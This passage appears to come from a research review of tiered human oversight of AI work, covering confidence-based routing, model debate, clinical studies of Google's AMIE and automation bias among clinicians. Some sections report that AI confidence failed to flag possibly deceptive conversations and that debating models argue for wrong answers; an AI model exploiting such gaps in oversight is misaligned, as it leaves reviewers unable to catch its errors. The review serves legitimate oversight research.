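Practice mattered a great deal. In a third round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of the weaker raters may have dropped out. The search results and quotations no longer helped these raters, and the full output with the verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An employer who designs AI support for new reviewers and never retests it could make experienced reviewers less accurate.

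#### The errors that nobody saw

This system sent sentences to human reviewers when the AI's confidence was low. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and that about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. Low confidence therefore detected errors with a sensitivity of about 47%, and its specificity was about 90%. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so wrong answers, so no human looked at them and better reviewers could not have caught them. They made up about three quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. To find out how many such errors there are, an organization has to audit a sample of its AI's confident answers.

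### The same method on other tasks

This approach suits fact-checking because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well and anyone can read a quotation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried similar methods in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, factual searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 members of the public took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

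On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. That gain could easily be luck, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so a system that always picked the correct answer when they disagreed could in principle have scored almost nine points higher than the AI alone. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions. In the conversations that might involve deception, it predicted whether the AI was right no better than chance. On one set of these conversations, people were about as accurate as the AI, and they tended to notice manipulation, while the AI detected technical threats. A human reviewer would be most useful in these cases,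 but an organization that relied on the AI's confidence wouldn't know which ones to send for review.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of AI help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on the others, and the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant. The help therefore worked mainly by getting people to adopt good suggestions rather than catch bad ones. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

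In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help with those it was unsure of. This improved results on some tasks that divide naturally, such as finding several facts, but scored zero on the possible deceptions. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously. Breaking a review into a checklist carries the same risk, particularly if the AI writes the checklist.

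### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for its weak points. The best-known results come from questions about stories that the debaters have read and the judge has not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues reported that human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with neither the debate nor the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

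These are large gains, but the conditions were favorable. The debaters could quote from the story, so judges had some reliable evidence even without reading it all. In most professional reviews, the judge already has the whole document but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. The single-expert baseline was also easy to beat, because a judge who always believed the expert would be right only half the time. Real models give their own best answer, which is usually correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which debate or any similar method had helped human judges more than a modern model's own best answer did.

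Later experiments have been less favorable to debate. Fact-checkers who saw two opposed outputs did no better than those who saw no output. They were not misled either, and may have ignored both outputs. But participants who read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers caught more of its errors. Debate may therefore be more useful for protecting against a wrong answer than for raising average accuracy.

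Most of these studies also record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers should check whether judges find the actual mistake, since someone who rejects a bad solution for a bad reason may have been lucky. They published a collection of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts marked the errors. Finding the actual mistake matters in tiered review too, though less than elsewhere. A reviewer who escalates a flawed contract because of the wrong clause has still sent it to the lawyer, but the lawyer may waste time on that clause, or approve the clause and miss the real problem.

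### Smaller questions for non-experts

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, ask non-experts for their preferences before the AI starts work, which is easier than judging the finished result. Someone who wants a website, for example, usually gives a vague description and can't check the resulting code. In the paper's system, an AI divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose between or rank a few options for each. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The AI adapts later questions to each answer, then writes a detailed specification.

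Zhou and colleagues scored each specification by the share of the user's real requirements it met. The most favorable comparison was with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the score rose from 0.36 after an ordinary conversation to 0.55, an improvement of 54%. The improvement was 19% over Google's own programming tool, which scored 0.46 without asking the user anything. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.62.

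In these main tests, another AI model simulated the users and had the full list of requirements. Real people often don't know what they want in such detail. The method also uses the one thing non-experts know better than anyone else, which is what they want. It could reduce work that fails review because the AI misunderstood the request, but no one can use it to check whether a diagnosis is correct.

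A specialist can often rule out one answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease but have no idea what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) calls such a judgment a complementary label and shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from many of them.

Suppose each question has four possible answers. The researchers pick one at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers check whether the AI chose that answer. The AI will never have chosen it when the AI is right, and will have chosen it about a third of the time when the AI is wrong, because the ruled-out answer is a random one of the three wrong answers. So if the AI chose the ruled-out answer 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30%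 of the time. In general, with K possible answers and a share q of cases in which the AI did not choose the ruled-out one, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Complementary labels require a larger sample than ordinary ones. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of answer options and A is the AI's accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is nearly four times as many.

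This could suit less-credentialed reviewers, who might learn to recognize one condition or one type of contract clause very well. But the formula assumes that they never rule out a correct answer, and it multiplies their mistakes. If 2% of the ruled-out answers were correct and the AI was right 97% of the time, the estimated error rate would be almost 9% rather than the true 3%. The method also measures only the AI's overall error rate, so it would help with an audit but leave most of the wrong answers unidentified.

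### Judging work that has no answer key

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, but often nobody does, as when a funder chooses between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

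Before the discussions, one expert's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that an expert held with strong confidence after discussion, and these were less than a fifth of the total. Discussion did not raise agreement among the less confident judgments, but it seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree.

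For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and the other models were no better than chance. The models were released between about October 2025 and August 2026, and none released after Fable 5 did better. Models improved enormously at mathematics and programming over the same months, so progress in those areas doesn't guarantee progress in this kind of judgment.

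Some of the models' failures had ordinary causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When they weren't shown that question, they did 17 points better on the 18 pairs it affected.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the experts might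 occasionally be right.

Even so, an organization can estimate how much such a model would help a reviewer. Suppose a less-credentialed reviewer also agrees with the experts 60% of the time, and that the reviewer's and model's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. They will give the same verdict on 52% of pairs, and that verdict will match the experts' 69% of the time. They will disagree on the other 48%, where the model's opinion will not help the reviewer decide which verdict is right. If the reviewer accepted the shared verdicts and sent the disagreements to the experts, the experts would still have to read almost half of the pairs, and nearly a third of the accepted verdicts would be wrong by the experts' standard.

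Another risk is that reviewers would judge such work by how well it reads. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with the work of human researchers in four areas of computer science. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. A reviewer who can assess the writing but not the likelihood of success would therefore miss the largest difference.

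AI support may still be useful for narrower questions whose answers a reviewer can check, such as whether someone has already run the proposed experiment or whether the budget adds up. The TASTE results give little reason to consult a model when choosing between two sound proposals, and they suggest that a single expert's hesitant opinion is not very useful either. An organization with a few hours of expert time might do better to have two experts discuss the proposals and act on the preferences they are both sure of.

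## Tiered review of AI in simulations and in practice

In the laboratory experiments, people judged separate questions, and their verdicts had no real consequences. Developers and clinics have also built complete systems in which an AI does a job and people at one or more levels review its work. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from simulations, though one study tested the feasibility of such a system with real patients. One company already uses such a system commercially, but the available evidence on it consists mostly of press reports and the company's own announcements.

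### An AI interviews the patient and a doctor signs

Google's medical chatbot AMIE can conduct a whole consultation by text, but giving a patient a diagnosis is normally a job for a licensed professional. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version called g-AMIE that leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. It works in four steps:

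1. The AI asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarizes what it has learned so the patient can correct it.
2. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
3. A third agent writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
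4. A doctor later reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor doesn't have to be available while the patient is typing. At the telehealth company Alan, by contrast, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Only half the cases involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently. The actors played each case three times, once to g-AMIE, once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once to an early-career physician. Median experience was 4.5 years for the 20 physicians, eight for the ten nurse practitioners and six for the ten physician assistants. The researchers told all 40 clinicians to withhold individual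 medical advice, as g-AMIE was meant to, and to write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview, and a separate panel of physicians graded the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
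| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after the doctor's review rated favorably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. They had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular are used to telling patients what they think as they go along. They also had to type everything, while an AI can write a long note without effort. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well people in any of these professions do their normal jobs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

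In this study, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI. Nobody tested whether they could review g-AMIE's notes and pass only the doubtful ones to a doctor, which is what an organization short of experts would want to know.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle about two thirds more patients. But the figure compares two different studies, and typing is a slow way to hold a consultation. The doctor also still reviews every case, so seeing two thirds more patients would use up all the time saved. A lower tier that settled cases by itself could save far more time, at the risk of missing some that the doctor should have seen.

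### What the doctors' edits did

The supervising physicians judged that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. Yet their edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits to the humans' notes improved the diagnoses more often, in 12 of the cases handled by early-career physicians and 10 of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

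One reason may be that g-AMIE's lists were better to begin with. A change to an already good list is more likely to harm it than to help, even when the editor is competent. The editors also had no training in the task. Many of their changes shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for favoring one diagnosis over another.

Some useful edits may not have shown up in the ratings. The supervising physicians often added advice to seek more urgent care, and they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE got wrong. g-AMIE made such errors about as often as the humans misremembered details, and a few could have mattered. In one case, it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

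The panel still judged that the supervising physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases. To find out whether its experts' edits improve the AI's work, an organization would have to grade the work before and after the edits. If it only counted the edits, it would see many here and might assume that they were improving the results.

### AMIE with real patients

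*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss at the appointment. The patient's doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary.

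A physician watched every chat by video link, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming.

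This is a good result for a first trial, but even if 3% of chats needed to be stopped, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one halfway through because of delays, so the safety record covers two models with about 50 patients each. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints.

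Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 90% of them and ranked it first for 56%. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' and its treatment plans as equally safe, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

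These ratings don't compare AMIE with clinicians working independently, because the clinicians could read its list first. AMIE tended to be more accurate in the 52 cases where no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Those cases may have been easier, but the study would also have counted AMIE as correct if a clinician adopted its suggestion and nobody tested it.

In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to email these documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so better software might fix the problem. In this study, though, a manager could not have safely assumed that a clinician had reviewed every AMIE interview before the appointment.

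The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It also used more physician time than it could have saved, since a physician had to watch every chat. That was a sensible precaution for research, but a clinic could not do it routinely.

### Medical assistants guided by AI

At Akido Labs, a health care company in California, a medical assistant meets the patient while the company's software, ScopeAI, listens and suggests what to ask next. Medical assistants in the United States usually have a year or less of training. According to HIT Consultant (2025), ScopeAI then produces a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log of the reasons for each decision. One doctor or other senior clinician can oversee a team of these assistants.

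*MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 that doctors approve or correct ScopeAI's recommendations after the visit. Doctors could do this without speaking to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but many other insurers required a conversation. The assistant is therefore more an interviewer than a reviewer, and the doctor who checks the recommendations may know only what the assistant and the software have recorded.

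The main evidence for ScopeAI in the same article is a test on past cases. Before using the system in a medical specialty, Akido required it to include the correct diagnosis among its top three suggestions at least 92% of the time. But Akido had not compared the outcomes of ScopeAI patients with those of patients at ordinary appointments. The 92% threshold also does not measure how often doctors notice when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, and a doctor who has not met the patient may have little reason to suspect that it is missing.

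In July 2026, Akido (2026) announced that it was expanding ScopeAI to build what it called the first "AI-native" health system in the United States. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* reports that the system covers about a million people in California, New York City and Rhode Island. It describes ScopeAI as giving physicians a head start on the diagnosis and reducing their paperwork during visits. Supporting a doctor who sees the patient is a much more cautious use than having assistants run the visit. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the business, so results from one may not apply to the other.

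ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot in India, uses tiers for a narrower purpose. Village health workers with a few weeks of training can ask it questions. Vedadi and colleagues explain that when the chatbot can't answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that can improve its later replies. The nurse-midwives spend time only on questions that nobody has yet answered, so they never see the wrong answers that the chatbot gives confidently.

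### AI agents as the lower tiers

Another way to save expert time is to have AI agents do all the early reviewing. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which up to six agents, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, work in three tiers. Each agent rates the case's risk, states its confidence, gives its reasons and says whether to escalate. The case moves up if any agent in the tier asks to escalate it, unless the tier above refuses. A final agent combines all the opinions, and the system can request human review.

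Kim and colleagues found that their system did better than single models and other groups of agents on four of five collections of medical safety questions. They also varied which models worked in which tier. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier and weaker ones above was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere. The opposite order was less safe, and removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most. This fits the arithmetic of tiered review, in which an expert can't correct a mistake that the first reviewer never passes on. It also suggests that saving money on the first tier is risky, whether its members are models or people.

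The system's requests for human review came with higher stated confidence than its other assessments, because the agents were often confident that a case was dangerous. Uncertainty was not the main trigger. Having a doctor review dangerous cases is sensible, but this rule will miss cases that the agents wrongly consider safe. The nurse practitioners in the veterans' emergency departments had a similar problem, because the measurable harm occurred among patients who looked fairly ordinary.

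Six doctors then reviewed the system's work on 20 triage scenarios. Their feedback raised its correct answers from 8 to 12 (40% to 60%), apparently without making any correct answers wrong. This is more encouraging than the edits to g-AMIE's notes, but the doctors had much more room to improve a system that was wrong 60% of the time. Four extra correct answers are also too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

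The doctors agreed moderately well about when the system needed a human, poorly about whether its final recommendations were appropriate, and not at all about whether it had dealt with the main safety risks. Experts may therefore be useful for deciding which cases to escalate even when they can't agree on how good an answer is.

### Overseers who did the work again

People can also waste the time that an AI saves them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. An AI had already graded two exercises with 41 answers each. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee its grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

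Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that checking this way took as much effort as grading. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary exam that it triggered old habits.

After discussing the problem, the groups proposed better strategies, which were to check answers that received no points or full points, unusual answers, and cases where a student narrowly failed. Each strategy misses some kinds of error. For example, one participant checked only answers with full marks, where the AI could only have been too generous. All the corrections therefore lowered students' grades, and the participant felt bad about it.

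The groups also designed their own software for the task. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that nobody would feel obliged to check every one. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Several wanted to start with the AI's least certain answers.

Faas and colleagues studied how people approached oversight but did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. The workshops had 12 participants and one short exercise, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that telling people to "oversee the AI" is not enough. Reviewers need to know which cases to look at, what to look for and when to stop.

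### Senior approval for AI-assisted code

Software companies already have senior engineers who can serve as a second tier of review. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI.

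The advantage of a rule like this is that it doesn't depend on junior engineers recognizing which changes are dangerous. But the lower tier makes no final decisions, so it saves the senior engineer time only if the junior engineer makes each change quicker to approve, perhaps by explaining the risky part and testing it beforehand.

The "AI-assisted" trigger is also becoming less selective as AI writes more code. At a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, it would cover almost every change. A company could instead require senior approval for changes to particular systems, such as payments or access permissions. A junior engineer or a simple program can apply that rule without judging whether the code is good. Some serious mistakes will occur in other systems, so the company would still need to audit a sample of the other changes.

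### When a computer checks the proof

A mathematical proof can be written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Neither medicine nor most software has this kind of checking. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computing. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. Roughly, the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean.

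In an ordinary review, an expert has to follow the argument and may miss a gap, especially if the writing is persuasive. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether the person running the check understands it. A less-credentialed reviewer with the right tool can therefore replace an expert in checking whether the steps are valid.

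Lean can't establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. For this result, someone has to confirm that the definitions describe the real 3-SAT problem and a realistic measure of computing time. For example, a definition that counted every multiplication as one step, however long the numbers were, could make very hard problems look easy. The proof might then be valid but have little bearing on real computers. A reviewer also has to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a trained non-expert could do much of this check.

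Experts also had to work out what the result changed. It also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis, and many results about the difficulty of other problems lost their support because they had assumed one of these two hypotheses. Whether P equals NP remained an open question. Within days, researchers posted simpler proofs, which help people understand why the result is true.

This is close to an ideal form of tiered review. The computer checks thousands of small steps, and experts read a short statement and think about some of its consequences. A similar arrangement can work for software when someone can specify exactly what a program must do, but the specification may be long and contain mistakes. Nobody can specify correct treatment of a patient in a comparable way.

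### The case that the human tier adds little

Some results suggest that a strong AI would do better without a human reviewer. In an early example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference materials. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the others' 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

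The gap was wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references got 22% of them right.

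Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases, but Microsoft's study included no specialists and had doctors work alone. The study also did not test whether a doctor's review improves the AI's diagnoses. Still, its results make it harder to assume that a generalist's review would improve them, and a less-trained reviewer would presumably find it even harder to do so. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, so the gap between AI and doctors may keep growing.

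Review gets harder to justify as AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. A reviewer who can overrule the AI helps only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. When the AI is right 83% of the time, it gives nearly five right answers for each wrong one, so a reviewer who spoils 5% of the right answers must correct more than 24% of the wrong ones. When the AI is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who spoils 1% of the right answers must correct 49% of the wrong ones to break even.

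This is a strong argument against letting less-credentialed reviewers rewrite a good AI's answers, but a weaker one against letting them flag answers for an expert. A false alarm takes some of the expert's time but leaves the AI's answer unchanged. The expert can still make the answer worse, as the edits to g-AMIE's notes show, so an organization should apply the same test to its experts.

Defenders of human review often reply that somebody has to be accountable, which is a good reason to have a named person in charge who can answer a complaint and stop using a faulty system. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE around the legal requirement that a licensed professional take responsibility for a patient's care. A participant in the grading workshops said of the students' marks that "we can't say it is the AI" that is responsible. But it doesn't follow that the accountable person should approve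 every case, because someone who signs hundreds of AI outputs a day may take the blame for mistakes they had no realistic chance of finding.

The better reply is that average accuracy counts a slightly wrong diagnosis and a fatal one equally, so a reviewer who makes many answers slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. Studies of a few hundred cases are too small to measure this. If an AI made a catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test of 304 cases would have about a 74% chance of containing none.

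This reply works only if human reviewers can catch the rare errors, though, and the studies of AI systems provide little evidence on whether they can. Tests with planted errors could help settle this if they included dangerous ones. The Boston study offers a small reason for optimism. Its supervisors spoke up in only three of 100 chats, but in one they told a patient when to seek emergency care. Such advice might save a life, even though it would hardly affect a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

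## When AI support is wrong and when skills fade

Human reviewers can protect against an AI's rare errors only if they reject its wrong advice. Several research teams have tested this by planting errors in AI suggestions and counting how many clinicians accepted them.

### Errors planted in the advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

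In an experiment with mammograms, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much correct ones raised it.

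A smaller 2026 study did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter looks at these images when readers used the tool.

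The tool's false alarms did less damage. Among healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three spots but scored them at only 10 to 35 out of 100. Without the tool, six readers wanted to recall the woman, and with it, two did. The low scores may have reassured readers. With this tool, the dangerous mistake was to mark nothing. A reviewer could likewise read an answer less carefully when the AI support raises no objection to it.

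Training people to be critical of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians on six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, and they could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

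About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every participant had taken the course and could use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

People can also notice that the AI is wrong and still do what it recommends. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors categorized breast images and chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee categorized the image correctly, the trainee still followed the estimate in choosing the next step 19.4% of the time. Employers should therefore check reviewers' decisions as well as their comments.

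### Whether experience protects people

The case for less-credentialed reviewers depends heavily on whether they are easier to mislead than experts. Two of the imaging experiments compared readers with different levels of experience. The second, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how readers of brain scans reacted when an AI reported an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

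| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Brain scans rated normal, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same scans rated normal, with a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |

In both experiments, the least experienced readers were misled most. The brain scan study had only three readers in each group, so one unusually gullible or stubborn reader could have changed the result considerably. But the same pattern appears in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested medical students and primary care doctors on ear infections. Its measure of automation bias, where a value above 1 means the AI misled people, fell from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years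 of experience.

The students were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI's was right. They were therefore worse than the doctors at telling good advice from bad, not simply more trusting. The Nigerian health workers had the same difficulty.

Research on AI advice in general is less clear. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved experts' and nonexperts' performance about equally, six found that it helped nonexperts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Most of the 45 studies used surveys or laboratory settings, and only three included nurses.

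These findings are compatible with the experiments with planted errors, because someone who follows a good AI more readily gains more on average but loses more when it is wrong. Two studies in the review compared how people with different levels of expertise responded to incorrect advice, and in both the experts were less likely to follow it.

An employer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily overlook how much worse inexperienced reviewers do than very experienced ones when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 98% of the time and reviewers perform as the radiologists did, the inexperienced ones will be right in 78.5% of all cases and the very experienced ones in 81.6%, a gap of about three points. In the 2% of cases where the AI is wrong, the gap will be about 26 points.

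Less-credentialed reviewers are probably easier to mislead, but these studies compared doctors and students by experience. They did not test people with a modest qualification and years of practice at one narrow task, who might resist bad advice better than a new doctor would. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so an expert who receives an escalated case with the AI's verdict attached could make the same mistake as the reviewer.

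### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers from an AI called CORA and the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers and could change their own answers.

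The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these, so committing to an answer first did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from this study how much answering first helped. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers also made a quick guess beforehand, and their confidence in its wrong answers still grew.

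Physicians kept their own right answer far less often when they thought at least one of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to switch may have read the sources more generously, but a citation that seems to support a wrong answer is also an obvious reason to believe it.

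Judging first also leaves a record of every case in which the AI changed someone's mind. At least 133 of the physicians' 736 answers changed. An expert who checked all the changed answers would have seen the 23 that physicians changed from right to wrong. But another 105 answers were wrong both before and after AI support, and the expert would have seen only those where the physician switched from one wrong answer to another.

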